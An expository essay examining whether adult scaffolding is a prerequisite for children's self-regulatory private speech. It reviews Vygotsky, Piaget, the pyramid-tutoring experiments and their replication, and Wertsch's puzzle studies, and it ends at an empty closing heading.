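# Adult scaffolding as a prerequisite for children's self-regulatory speech

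## Private speech and the claim that adults must come first

Private speech is talk directed at oneself, aloud or in a whisper, usually during a task or a game. Young children do a lot of it. For example, a four-year-old might do a jigsaw puzzle with her father, who tells her to look for the corners first, asks where the blue pieces go, and says "try turning it" when a piece doesn't fit. The next day, she does the puzzle alone and says to herself "corners first", then "where's the blue?", then "turn it", mostly repeating his words.

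Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about where private speech comes from and whether it helps children. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that it begins as guidance from other people, which the child then takes over and uses on herself. If he was right, children whom adults guide badly, or hardly at all, should have poorer private speech and, as a result, poorer self-control. The much stronger claim that adult guidance is a prerequisite, without which private speech would not develop at all, does not follow from his theory alone.

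### The basic terms

Winsler's research review, *Still Talking to Ourselves after All These Years*, defines private speech as audible speech not addressed to another person, and treats whispering as a partly hidden form of it. The psychologist John Flavell coined the term in 1966; older texts use "egocentric speech". Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define inner speech as the experience of language without audible articulation, but concede that this is too simple because the experience varies so much. Vygotsky thought that private speech turns into inner speech. That is still the standard account among his followers, and Fernyhough (2026), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Inner Speech*, describes private speech as an interim stage on the way to inner speech.

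Other-regulation is the control of a child's attention and actions by another person, through words, gestures or physical help. The father's "try turning it" and his hand on the piece are both examples. Self-regulation is a person's control of their own attention, feelings and actions in the service of a goal. Researchers call some of the mental processes behind it executive function. Rivera Valdez and López Cortés (2024), in *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*, describe executive function as the capacity to plan and control one's actions in line with a goal, and divide it into working memory, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. A child playing a sorting game has to remember the rule, resist the tempting wrong answer, and switch when the rule changes. Tests of this kind capture only part of self-regulation, since a child can do well at them in a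 quiet room and still be overwhelmed by losing a toy.

The claim that adults must come first concerns self-regulatory speech, the part of private speech that guides what the child does. Much private speech has other uses, and Alderson-Day and Fernyhough list pretend play, language practice and rehearsal for social encounters among them.

### How researchers decide that speech is private

Researchers can't directly observe whom a child is addressing, so they rely on outward signs. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2013), in *Individual differences in children's private speech*, filmed 148 five-year-olds playing with props for a pretend ice cream parlour. Each child's mother sat in the corner with a booklet of questionnaires, and an experimenter stayed in the room but spoke only if the child approached her. The researchers divided the transcripts into utterances, starting a new one whenever the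 child paused for at least two seconds or changed the subject.

An utterance counts as social if it shows any of these signs:

- The child holds eye contact with an adult.
- The child looks at or touches an adult, or the adult does something that involves the child within two seconds.
- The child uses the adult's name, or stays on the topic of what the adult has just said.
- The utterance comes less than two seconds after another social utterance.

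Everything else counts as private speech. Davis and colleagues sorted it into eleven kinds, including plans ("I need a purple one"), commands to the self ("Get one more"), questions ("Where's the blue?"), fantasy talk on behalf of a teddy bear, and humming. They grouped whispers, mutters and silent lip movements as covert private speech and did not try to code what the child was saying.

Coders can apply the rule for separating social from private speech consistently. When Rivera Valdez and López Cortés used a version of it with 86 Mexican preschoolers, a second coder who did not know the hypotheses checked a quarter of the transcripts and agreed with the first on 99% of these decisions. But coders can agree and still be wrong, because the signs they rely on can mislead. If a girl asks her mother for help after three seconds of silence while looking at the toy, coders following the rule would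 classify her request as private speech.

The opposite mistake, counting private speech as social, matters more here. Suppose the father says "corners first" and the girl repeats "corners first" under her breath, as an instruction to herself. She has kept to his topic and spoken within two seconds, so her utterance counts as social. The rule therefore probably leaves out some of the private speech that children take most directly from adults, just when they would be starting to use an adult's guidance to guide themselves.

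Counting private speech also gives a poor estimate of inner speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that a child who constantly talks aloud may do so because she has little inner speech yet, while a silent child may be using inner speech all the time.

### Vygotsky's law, and Piaget against it

The theory rests on what Vygotsky presented as a general law of development. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, Vygotsky (1978) writes that "every function in the child's cultural development appears twice", first between people and then inside the child. He applies this to voluntary attention, logical memory and the formation of concepts, and calls the change from outer to inner "internalization".

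Vygotsky's example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away and fails. The mother sees the outstretched hand, takes it as a request and comes to help. The child begins to use the movement as a gesture meant for her only later. So on his account, other people give the movement its meaning before the child does.

The best-known example involving speech comes from Vygotsky's collaborator R. E. Levina, whose experiments he describes in *Mind in Society* (1978). Levina gave a girl of four and a half a stool and a stick and asked her to get candy from a cupboard. The girl climbed up and felt along the shelf with the stick, talking as she went. She considered another stool, tried it, said it didn't work, decided to use the stick, and knocked the candy down. She then said that the stick had worked and the stool had not. When the experimenters tried to stop children from talking during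 such tasks, they either failed or found that the child froze. Vygotsky thought the children had earlier used this kind of speech to ask an adult for help and were now directing it at themselves. When the adult left the room or did not answer, they immediately switched to talking to themselves.

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who first described private speech in 1923, took it as a sign that young children cannot yet adopt a listener's point of view. He thought it served no useful function and faded at around seven or eight, as children began to want real cooperation with others.

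To test this, Vygotsky and his colleagues put obstacles in children's way. A child about to draw would find that the paper or the right coloured pencil was missing. Vygotsky reports in *Thinking and Speaking* that the share of egocentric speech was almost twice as high as among children who met no such obstacle. One child who couldn't find a blue pencil told himself to use the red one and wet it, so that it would go dark and look blue. Older children often worked out an answer silently and, when asked, described thoughts much like those the younger children had spoken aloud. Vygotsky concluded that egocentric speech "goes underground" and becomes inner speech rather than dying off.

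These experiments count against the idea that self-talk is a useless by-product, but they are much weaker evidence about where it comes from. A child who talks more when her pencil is missing is probably using speech to deal with the problem, but she might have got the words and the habit from anywhere. The switch to self-talk when the adult leaves is more relevant to the question of origin. It fits the idea that the child is standing in for the absent adult, though it would also happen if she had lost her audience and kept talking.

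Piaget read Vygotsky's criticisms about twenty-five years after they were published. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks*, Piaget (1962) accepts that egocentric speech is the starting point of inner speech. But he does not consider egocentric speech fully social, because a child who wrongly assumes that her listener thinks as she does is in contact with another person without really cooperating. By then the two men disagreed less about what becomes of private speech than about what other people contribute to it.

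### How self-talk changes with age

The largest set of figures comes from a 2003 study by Adam Winsler and Jack Naglieri. They gave the same planning task to 2,156 American children aged 5 to 17, recorded any talking or whispering, and asked about silent speech. Overt self-talk fell steadily, from 43% of the five-year-olds to 10% of the 17-year-olds. Reported inner speech rose from 4% in the youngest group to about 30% in the oldest. Whispering and muttering rose from 13% at five to a peak of 28% at nine, then fell to around 11% in the teens. Each percentage is the share of children who used that kind of speech at least once.

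Winsler reports that about 60% of children at every age used some kind of verbal strategy. That figure can only be approximate, because the percentages for the separate kinds put the total for the oldest groups at little more than 50%, even if no teenager used two kinds. Still, the broad pattern is that how children talk to themselves changes with age more than whether they do.

The inner-speech figures are the least reliable. Researchers can hear muttering, but they have to ask children about silent speech, and people often misreport their own speech. In other studies that Winsler reviews, between half and two thirds of adults denied having talked to themselves aloud when they had just done so. Five-year-olds are unlikely to report silent speech more accurately, and some of the rise from 4% to 30% may come from children getting better at noticing it.

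Winsler and other colleagues followed two groups of preschoolers over six months and looked at shares of utterances rather than of children. By about age four and a half, roughly 60% of private speech was whispered or muttered, 30% was audible and about the task, and 10% was about something else.

Overt self-talk depends on more than age. It is most common when a task is new and hard, and fades as the person masters the task, in adults as well as in children. When researchers filmed adolescents and adults folding paper, sitting exams or typing in data, 98% to 100% of them talked to themselves at some point. Schooling may also matter. Among adults at a Spanish education centre, those with more literacy and formal education used less private speech, and more of what they did use was whispered or muttered.

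The age figures are of limited help in the dispute about origins. Piaget also expected overt self-talk to decline. The rise and fall in whispering fits Vygotsky's account, but it also fits that of the behaviourist John B. Watson, who thought that speech simply gets quieter until it becomes thought. The rise in inner speech does count against Piaget's early view that self-talk disappears without anything replacing it, but he later gave up that view, so this evidence no longer favours Vygotsky over him. The study also did not measure how the participants' parents had talked to them.

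### The argument, and where "prerequisite" comes in

The case for adult guidance can be set out in four premises:

1. Self-regulatory speech derives from other-regulation.
2. The quality of adult guidance affects that speech.
3. The speech improves self-control.
4. Nothing else can supply what the adult supplies.

Scaffolding is temporary help that an adult adjusts to the child's progress and then withdraws. Vygotsky's followers expect it to matter most in the zone of proximal development, which *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) defines as the tasks a child can manage with guidance from someone who knows more.

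On the strong reading of "prerequisite", adult scaffolding is necessary for self-regulatory speech. On the moderate reading, scaffolding improves the speech, and on the weak reading, it shapes only the speech's content and style. On all three readings, Premise 3 extends the conclusion from the child's speech to her self-control.

The strong reading needs premise 4 because knowing where self-regulatory speech usually comes from does not settle whether it could come from elsewhere. Suppose the first three premises are true and the fourth is false. Children do get their self-regulatory speech from being regulated by others, good adult guidance does make it better, and the speech does help. But an older brother who plays with the girl every day can do the father's job, so she would still learn to tell herself "corners first" without him. Adult scaffolding would then not be necessary.

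The brother's case is consistent with the moderate reading. However good he is, children with better adult guidance may still end up with more useful self-talk. His case is also consistent with the weak reading, on which children who have been guided by adults should only pick up some of the adults' phrasing and manner.

| Reading | What it asserts about self-regulatory speech | Premises it relies on | What would count against it |
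|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | It does not develop without adult scaffolding | 1 and 4 | Children with little or no scaffolding who develop it anyway |
| Moderate | Better scaffolding makes it better | 2 | Better scaffolding that makes no difference to it |
| Weak | Scaffolding affects only its content and style | 1, limited to wording and manner | Self-talk that bears no trace of how adults guided the child |

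Premise 4 has little support in Vygotsky's own text. His law concerns relations "between people", and he states it without requiring that the other person be an adult or adjust help to the child's progress. In *Thinking and Speaking*, he takes one of his parallels from Piaget's account of how arguments between children give rise to the beginnings of logical reflection. Vygotsky suggests that something similar happens when a child starts talking to herself as she has talked with others.

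Piaget's 1962 reply also casts some doubt on the claim that adults must come first. He denies that children always learn new concepts through adult teaching, and prefers schools that set up situations in which children work things out for themselves. He was writing about concepts, not self-talk. An adult still has to arrange these situations, but that is much less help than guiding a child step by step.

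An imaginary friend is another possible substitute for a real conversation partner. Davis and colleagues found that five-year-olds with imaginary companions were more likely to use whispered or muttered private speech than children without them, after controlling for social class, verbal ability, how much the child talked and session length. They suggest that talking with an invented partner may have some of the same effects as talking with a real one. But children whose private speech is already more developed may also be more likely to invent companions. Either way, these children presumably learned to converse with real people first, so the finding is at most evidence that children can build on what they learned from others.

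Vygotskians have already given up a similar claim, that private speech is a necessary stage for verbal thought. Children may be able to hold the sounds of words in mind by about 18 months, well before private speech, and Alderson-Day and Fernyhough accept that this rules the claim out. They reply that Vygotsky's theory concerns the use of language to regulate oneself, not the bare capacity for it. That seems fair, and it means the adult has to supply only a way of using words to regulate oneself, since the child can already hold them in mind.

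One could defend premise 4 by requiring less of adults, but scaffolding would then be helpful rather than necessary. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe private speech as almost universal, so if adults are indispensable, nearly every child must be getting enough from them. Perhaps ordinary talk and occasional instruction are enough. In that case, the prerequisite is ordinary contact with adults who speak, without the careful adjustment and gradual withdrawal of help that scaffolding involves.

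## What makes adult help scaffolding

Nearly every adult who spends time with a young child helps her with something, so researchers must specify the kind of help before they can test whether children need it. Vygotsky's followers specify it with two ideas, the zone of proximal development and scaffolding. Researchers often treat the two as a single theory, although different people proposed them more than forty years apart.

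### The zone of proximal development

The zone of proximal development began as a criticism of mental tests. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), a new translation of a text from the 1930s, Vygotsky imagines two children who both test at a mental age of seven. The tester then gives them harder problems and helps with leading questions, examples and demonstrations. With this help, one child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets no further than problems for children of seven and a half. The zone is the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with this kind of help, so it is two years for the first child and six months for the second.

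Vygotsky held that children can imitate only what they are already close to understanding, however much an adult helps. He therefore expected an adult's help to reveal abilities that were still forming, and predicted that a child would soon do alone what she could now do with an adult.

He thought that only some teaching promotes development. Someone who learns to type gains a skill but otherwise changes little, while a child who learns to write, he thought, changes as deeply as when learning to talk.

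Vygotsky writes in this text that teaching sets off developmental processes that would not arise without it. On this point he comes closer to the strong reading than he does in his general law. However, "teaching" is a narrow translation of the Russian word *obuchenie*. Myra Barrs, who edited the translation, notes that the word covers an activity that teacher and student share, and Vygotsky counts a small child's first questions about the names of things as part of her education. In the older English version in *Mind in Society*, the help can also come from "more capable peers." So here, as in his general law, he treated learning from other people as the necessary condition.

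### Teaching children to build a pyramid

Vygotsky left open what a good helper should do. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross took up that question in the 1976 paper that made "scaffolding" a term in psychology, but they did not mention Vygotsky. In *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, Stone (1998) traces the first explicit link between scaffolding and Vygotsky's zone of proximal development to a 1979 paper by Courtney Cazden.

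Wood, Bruner and Ross defined scaffolding as help that enables a child to reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". The adult takes charge of the parts that are too hard, so that the child can concentrate on the parts she can manage. As Stone points out, the child should not just finish the task with the adult but also come away with a better grasp of how it works, and so need less help next time.

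In their study, a tutor taught 30 children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid out of 21 wooden blocks. Wood (1986), in *Aspects of teaching and learning*, describes the pyramid as five square levels of four blocks each, each level smaller than the one below, with a single block on top. To make a level, the child joins two blocks with a peg and a hole, joins two more, and fits the pairs together. Any peg fits any hole, so there are many ways to get it wrong. The tutor let the children do as much as they could by themselves. She tried words first and gave more direct help only when a child needed it.

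The five levels take 15 joins, three for each level. *child psychology topic 4*, an anonymous set of study notes, gives these results:

| Age | Joins made without help | Success after the tutor showed the child what to do | Success after the tutor told the child what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 | More than 75% | 80% | 57% |

Showing worked better than telling at every age. The real advantage may be larger than measured, because the tutor tried telling first and so probably did much of her showing when a child was already stuck. The three-year-olds also rejected many of her suggestions, especially the spoken ones, while the older children rarely rejected any. This makes it harder to argue that three-year-olds build private speech from an adult's instructions, since they used spoken help least well. They might still pick up phrases before they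 can act on them.

Even the youngest children had some idea of what they were aiming for. Wood reports that three-year-olds would take apart a construction that didn't look like the tutor's, but almost never one that did. Wood, Bruner and Ross thought that a child has to recognise a solution before she can produce it, so the tutor's role is to help a child who can recognise the solution but can't yet produce it.

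The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the tutoring helped. It did produce a list of six things that a tutor does for a child:

- **Recruitment** means getting the child interested in the task. The tutor might join two blocks and ask what else they could make.
- **Reduction in degrees of freedom** means cutting down the choices. Some mothers who taught the same puzzle rested a hand over a block so that their child would not get absorbed in it.
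- **Direction maintenance** means keeping the child on course. If she starts using the blocks as cars, the tutor asks what the tower needs next.
- **Marking critical features** means drawing attention to what matters, as in "I think it's too small to go on top there."
- **Frustration control** means keeping failure bearable. When a block slips for the third time, the tutor agrees that it's a tricky one.
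- **Demonstration** means showing what a good solution looks like. The tutor finishes a join that the child has half made.

### The contingency rule

None of the six functions settles how much help to give at a particular moment. Wood and David Middleton had looked at that in an earlier study, in which mothers taught the pyramid to their own four-year-olds however they liked. They sorted everything the mothers did into five levels, according to how much control the adult took over the child's next step. The examples are from Wood:

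| Level | Kind of help | Example | What the child still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General prompt | "Now you make something" | Choose a step and carry it out |
| 2 | Specific instruction | "Get four big blocks" | Find the blocks and fit them together |
| 3 | Pointing out material | Points to the blocks | Work out how they fit |
| 4 | Preparing material | Turns two pairs so that the hole faces the peg | Push them together |
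| 5 | Demonstrating | Joins the pairs | Watch |

Under the contingency rule, the adult gives more help as soon as the child fails and, after she succeeds, less help the next time. van de Pol and colleagues call this the contingent shift principle. They stress that no particular amount of control makes help contingent. Whether a demonstration is the right response depends on what the child has just done.

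The score is a simple proportion:

contingency = responses that follow the rule ÷ all responses to the child's successes and failures

Suppose the father from the jigsaw example is now helping his daughter with the pyramid, and she makes ten attempts:

| Attempt | Level of help before it | Result | Level of help he gives next | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Failure | 2 | Yes |
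| 2 | 2 | Failure | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Success | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Success | 2 | No |
| 5 | 2 | Failure | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | Failure | 3 | No |
| 7 | 3 | Failure | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | 4 | Success | 5 | No |
| 9 | 5 | Success | 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 3 | Success | 1 | Yes |

He follows the rule seven times out of ten and scores 0.7. On attempt 6 he repeats what he has already tried, perhaps in more detail, when his daughter needs a different kind of help. Wood considers this mistake typical of tutors in *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*. On attempt 8 he takes over just after she has succeeded. Some versions of the rule allow the tutor to move only one level at a time. Under those versions, his last two responses would also be errors and he would score 0.5.

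A mother can be warm, talkative and helpful throughout and still score 0 out of 10 if she never changes the amount of help she gives. She might praise every block, chat about the colours, and show her daughter where each piece goes before letting her try. She demonstrates the next step after a success and repeats the demonstration after a failure, so the girl gets the same amount of help either way. A bored parent who said "have a go" ten times would also score 0.

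A single score can hide which kind of error a parent makes. One parent might make all her errors after the child fails, leaving the child stuck, while another might make all of his after the child succeeds and keep control of the task throughout. They could score the same, but only the second is failing at withdrawal, the gradual handing over of the task to the child. If children learn to guide themselves by taking over an adult's role, his errors are probably more serious.

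The score also leaves out much of what makes help well judged. Wood later distinguished how much help to give from what to work on next and whether to step in at all. He had once thought the timing was straightforward, but came to believe that nobody can say in advance how long to let a particular child struggle. When he and Heather Wood built computer tutors, they avoided the problem by having the computer help only when the learner asked.

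### Does following the rule help children learn?

In the study of mothers, the more often a mother followed the rule, the more of the pyramid her child could build alone afterwards. But Wood notes that children who know less tend to ask for help less often when they are in trouble, and to make less use of the help they get. A mother may therefore score low on following the rule partly because her child is struggling and gives her few signs of what help to offer.

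Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they decide who gets which kind of help. Wood, Wood and Middleton ran such an experiment in 1978 with 32 three-year-olds in four groups of eight. The tutor taught one group contingently, adjusting the help by one level according to how the child had done with the previous piece. A second group got only demonstrations, and a third only spoken instructions. With the "swing" group, the tutor alternated between the most and least explicit help, however the child was doing. When the children later tried the puzzle alone, the contingent group did significantly better than the others.

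Stone calls the results ambiguous because the researchers had not measured how well the children could do the puzzle before the lesson. With only eight children in a group, a few able or determined ones could have produced the results.

In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick adds that the reported effects were implausibly large, between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 3.25 means that a randomly chosen child from the contingent group would outscore one from the comparison group about 99 times in 100. A modest change in how an adult helps with a puzzle is very unlikely to make that much difference.

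Hendrick's article relies on a replication by Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), *What it takes to tutor*. They registered their plan in advance, used the original puzzle and randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of instruction. Contingently taught children did no better than the others when they worked alone afterwards. Hendrick reports no significant differences in the children's results, efficiency or independence. He also reports strong statistical evidence that there was no effect, which is a stronger finding than a failure to detect one.

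The tutors' performance does not explain why the results differed from those of 1978. Smit and colleagues calculate that their tutors followed the prescribed instruction 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in the original study. Wood had put the original figure at about 85%. The swing condition is a poor contrast because a child who fails after a vague prompt gets a demonstration next, as the rule requires. But the children who saw only demonstrations did just as well, even though their help was never adjusted.

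The difference seems to come from the original contingent group. According to Hendrick, the results for the other three groups were much the same in both studies, but the eight children taught contingently in 1978 made far more attempts than their counterparts in the replication. The 1978 children may simply have been unusually keen.

Smit also told Hendrick that many children in the replication lost attention and that the younger three-year-olds found the puzzle much harder than the older ones. If some of them couldn't follow any lesson, the study would have had trouble detecting the benefits of a good one. But the children in the original study were also three, so this can't restore confidence in the original result. It leaves open whether contingent help works better with older children. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit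 says that the study does not show scaffolding never works, and that timing and dosage need much more attention.

Two other experiments that Stone describes were more favourable. Pacifici and Bearison tested 29 three-year-olds on puzzles before and after a session with an adult. Twenty worked with an experimenter who adjusted the help step by step, and nine worked with their mothers, who adjusted it less consistently. The experimenter's group improved more, but a stranger trained to teach the puzzle differs from a mother in many other ways. Day and Cordon's study is better evidence. They taught 64 third graders, most of whom would have been eight or nine, to solve balance-scale problems, and gave half of them adjusted help. The children who received adjusted help learned faster and retained more, even after the researchers allowed for verbal intelligence, impulsivity and achievement orientation.

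The case for contingent help is therefore weak for three-year-olds and somewhat better for children a few years older. None of these results is about private speech, so they don't refute the premise that the quality of adult guidance affects how children talk to themselves. But the 1978 experiment, which was the best-known reason for thinking that contingent help is especially effective, no longer supports that conclusion.

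Frequent, highly contingent tutoring can't be a condition for private speech, because private speech is almost universal and such tutoring is rare. Wood concedes that highly contingent tutoring is uncommon in everyday life and "almost impossible to achieve in practice". Stone cites a study in which middle-class parents at a children's science museum rarely had a sustained exchange with their children about the mathematics on display. Wood also saw some children make extraordinary progress with tutors who were far from contingent, and he doubts that a species designed to survive by collaborating would be so "brittle" that it could learn only from near-perfect tutors.

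Contingent help can also come from another child. Wood describes two six-year-olds who had to decide whether they had enough money for an 18-pence eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded that they didn't. Although no one had asked her to teach, the girl held up the coin, said that it was ten, and slowly counted on from there. She then let him try, and he got it right. The next day he could do a range of similar problems alone. The researchers had picked children who were about to grasp the idea, and most of the other young tutors were much less skilful.

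### What studies measure instead

Roy Pea (2004) complains in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that the concept of scaffolding has become very broad. Van de Pol and colleagues found that most studies of scaffolding do not measure whether the adult adjusts help to what the child has just done. Many use related measures of good parenting or teaching, on which a parent can score well without scaffolding.

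| Measure | What the adult does | How the father could do this without scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Deliberately tries to get the child to learn something | Explains jigsaws for five minutes before she touches a piece |
| Sensitivity | Notices the child's signals, reads them correctly and responds promptly | Sees that she is upset, comforts her and finishes the puzzle for her |
| Authoritative parenting | Combines warmth with firm rules and gives reasons for them | Explains why puzzles go away before bedtime, but never does one with her |
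| Autonomy support | Offers choices and encourages the child to solve problems herself | Lets her pick the puzzle, then watches her fail without offering a hint |

Sensitivity is the closest to contingency, because both require the adult to respond to the child. But sensitivity also includes responding to signs that the child is bored or tired, when comfort may be better than a hint. Autonomy support and the contingency rule both call for the adult to step back after a success. They can conflict after a failure, because the rule requires more help at once and an autonomy-supportive parent may prefer to wait.

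Of the related concepts, authoritative parenting is the least like scaffolding. It describes how a parent behaves across many situations, and researchers often measure it with a questionnaire. A mother can truthfully report that she is warm and explains her rules, but her answers don't show what she does when her child can't get a block to fit.

Parents who do well on one of these measures probably tend to do well on the others, and they may also talk more or have had more schooling. If the children of sensitive mothers have more mature private speech or better executive function, that is evidence that something about those mothers or their homes matters, but it can't show that the mothers' scaffolding was responsible.

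### Is scaffolding too narrow for Vygotsky's theory?

Some Vygotskians think that scaffolding, however well researchers measure it, is a poor interpretation of the zone of proximal development. Builders put up scaffolding for a particular building. Peg Griffin (2005), in *Re: Scaffolding*, a message to an online discussion, argues that the metaphor therefore leads teachers to ask how much help a learner needs to reach an answer the teacher already knows. She thinks the zone allows a more open question: "With this little bit of help, what will the learner do?"

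Stone collects similar complaints. One critic feared that insensitive teachers would use scaffolding to impose a structure on their students. Others objected that scaffolding suggests adding more of the same knowledge, when development often means reorganising what one already knows. In Vygotsky's contrast between typing and writing, learning to build the pyramid looks more like learning to type, because the child gains a skill but perhaps nothing else about her thinking changes.

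Wood answers the charge that the tutor runs everything by saying that a contingent tutor has to follow the child. If a perfectly contingent tutor taught two children, an observer could tell which of them was struggling just by watching the tutor. He also says that a tutor must be ready to change plans, and recalls that some children built the pyramid from the corners outwards, which he had never foreseen although he designed the puzzle. He calls this "leading by following". It is a good answer about how the child builds, but the adult has still decided what the child will build.

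The charge that scaffolding is tied to particular tasks is harder to answer. Stone would keep the metaphor, partly because it captures the way other people guide children's learning for a time and then withdraw. But he notes that its inventors, who meant the help to change the child's understanding, said little about how it does so. He describes one study that offers some evidence of wider effects. Hodapp and colleagues watched 17 mothers play games such as peekaboo with their babies every month from 8 to 16 months of age. The mothers gave less help as the babies improved, and babies could find a hidden mother in the game at least a month before they showed the same skill in a standard test with hidden objects. One would expect this order if the game had taught them, but also if babies find their mothers easier to look for, or more worth finding, than a hidden toy.

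For self-regulatory speech, the child needs to carry over a way of approaching problems, and the contingency score doesn't measure whether the tutor's help provides one. Wood warns that if a tutor draws attention only to clues in the immediate situation, the child may learn nothing she can use elsewhere. When the father says "corners first", his daughter can repeat it to herself in front of any jigsaw, but she can use "the blue one with the duck goes at the bottom" only for this one. Both are specific verbal instructions at level 2, and either could be the correct response under the rule.

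## How an adult's guidance could become a child's own speech

A girl who says "corners first" to herself may only be repeating a phrase. To guide herself with it, she has to say it at the right moment and then act on it. For a long time, her father noticed when that moment had come. Vygotsky held that responsibility for noticing the right moment passes from adult to child, but he left most of the steps for his successors to work out.

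The American psychologist James Wertsch proposed four steps by which an adult's guidance could become a child's own speech in a 1979 paper, *From Social Interaction to Higher Psychological Processes*, after watching mothers help their preschool children copy a puzzle of a truck. *The Adult-Child Dyad as a Problem-Solving System* (Wertsch, McNamee and colleagues, 1980) describes the puzzle. Each piece of the truck's body fits in only one place, so a child can finish that part by trial and error. The six cargo squares are the same size and differ only in colour, and the pile of pieces includes squares that don't belong. To get the cargo right, someone has to remember to look at the finished model.

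### Wertsch's four levels

The exchanges below are constructed. They imagine the father and daughter from the jigsaw example trying the truck puzzle at different ages.

At the first level, the girl does not share her father's idea of what they are doing. He points to the model and says, "Let's make ours like that one. What goes in the back?" She lines up three squares on the carpet and tells him, "This is a road." He tries again, but she drives a square along the road, so he puts the piece in himself.

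At the second level, she follows explicit directions one at a time. "See the purple square on that truck?" he asks. "Find me a purple one." She finds it. "Now put it in the corner of ours." She does, then looks up and waits. She has done everything correctly, but she couldn't explain why they keep looking at the other truck.

By the third level, a hint is enough. Her father asks, "Which one do you need now?" He hasn't mentioned the model, but she looks at it, says "white", and picks out a white square.

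At the fourth level, the adult sits beside the child and says nothing. "What's next?" she asks, looking at the model. "Black. Where's black?" She finds it and puts it in. She now asks the questions he used to ask, as well as answering them. Pacifici (1989) explains in *The Regulation of Task Activities in Natural and Idealized Dyadic Interactions* that, for Vygotsky, a child talking to herself plays both parts in the dialogue, directing and following.

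### How a child moves up a level

Wertsch thought that children usually follow an adult's directions before they understand the goal. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on J.V. Wertsch's 'From Social Interaction to Higher Psychological Processes'* (Saxe, 2008), he argues that the child carries out the adult's instructions and then tries to make sense of how the words and her actions fit together. After the girl has put a few squares where her father pointed, she can see that the two trucks are starting to look alike, and his talk about "the other one" begins to make sense.

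Saxe gives an example of how much a child may have to work out. When a mother points at some buses and says "four", she could mean the number 4 bus, the fourth bus to go by, or that there are four buses. Her child can know the word and see the buses but still misunderstand her.

Hints make the child do more of this work. "Which one do you need now?" takes for granted that she knows where to find the answer, so she has to supply the missing step. Stone uses "prolepsis" for speech that presupposes something the listener doesn't yet know and so pushes her to work it out. *Review Chapter 6*, a message to an online discussion of his work, makes the useful objection that speakers need not intend this. A father may leave out the model because it is obvious to him.

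### What the puzzle study found

Wertsch and colleagues filmed 18 mother-child pairs, six at each of three ages. They counted a child's look at the model as other-regulated if the mother had just pointed to it, mentioned it or given a hint that required looking at it. They counted any other look as self-regulated. They also recorded how often the mother helped again between the look and the correct placement of the square.

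| Average age | Looks that the mother prompted | Further help after a prompted look | Further help after an unprompted look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 9 months | 76% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 years 7 months | 29% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 years 5 months | 13% | 33% | 35% |

Children of all three ages looked at the model about equally often, between 1.7 and 1.9 times per cargo square, but the older children looked without a reminder and made better use of what they saw. The youngest children had mastered neither skill, and they needed more help almost every time, even when they had looked on their own. Remembering to look and knowing how to use the information seem to be separate achievements.

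The study's results fit Wertsch's levels, but it tested different children at each age, so it did not show any child moving up through them. The researchers also found no overall shift towards unprompted looks within a session of about 20 minutes. Pacifici describes an earlier study by Wertsch's group that did report such a shift, but with data from only two children.

Another problem is that, under the counting rule, more of a child's looks count as self-regulated when the mother says less, whatever the child has learned. Mothers may have said less to the four-year-olds because they could see that the children already knew what to do. The figures would then show that mothers responded to their children's development, but not that they caused it.

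Saxe also asks what evidence would show that the mother plays a causal role. In a later study in Brooklyn, he and his colleagues asked children to fetch as many pennies as there were Cookie Monsters on a board. Mothers set a simpler goal when the child failed and a more ambitious one when the child succeeded. Children who did not count properly alone were likely to count with their mothers' help. The mothers and children were clearly adjusting to each other, but that doesn't show what the children could do afterwards as a result.

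### Why the adult has to step back

Suppose the father stays at the second level and spends a year giving kind, clear, correct directions for every square. His daughter becomes very good at following them, but she never needs to ask "what's next?" because he always tells her first. In Science Trends' *The Balance Of Parenting*, researchers who studied mothers of toddlers similarly argue that even a sensitive parent may direct a child so constantly that she gets little practice in directing herself.

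Díaz, Neal and Amaya-Williams (2012), in their chapter *The social origins of self-regulation* (first published in 1990), help explain why obedience is not enough. They read Vygotsky as saying that a young child's attention and memory are at first controlled by whatever is in front of her. Self-regulation develops as plans and goals that she forms herself take over. When a bright red square catches the girl's eye, her father can stop her from using it by telling her to find the purple one. She then resists the red square by following his plan rather than her own, so if he always does this, she remains under outside control.

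On this theory, stepping back too early doesn't help either. A father who leaves his daughter at the first level gives her plenty of freedom, but she has not yet heard the questions she is supposed to start asking herself.

Pacifici reviews three studies in which some tutors gave children more direction, and more explicit direction, than others did. The more directive tutors were rural mothers, other children, and mothers of children with language disorders. The children they taught moved less clearly towards regulating themselves. The theory predicts this, but tutors also have more reason to take over when a child is struggling.

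The size of the steps may matter too. Pacifici's experiment was apparently the one with 29 children that Stone describes, although Pacifici reports that mothers taught 20 of them. The more levels a mother jumped, on average, from one piece of help to the next, the less her child improved at working alone. Well-adjusted help also improved performance only on a similar puzzle, not on a task with patterned blocks. If children were taking over a general way of guiding themselves, one would hope to see some benefit on the blocks too, though a single short session may be too little.

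The adult doesn't have to step back on purpose. A father who usually directs every move may go to answer the phone, and his daughter can then try giving the directions herself. Vygotsky observed that children switched to talking to themselves when the adult left the room. So the mechanism seems to need an adult who gives some direction and is sometimes absent or busy, which describes nearly every parent. This helps explain how private speech could be almost universal when skilled tutoring is rare.

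### From private speech to silent thought

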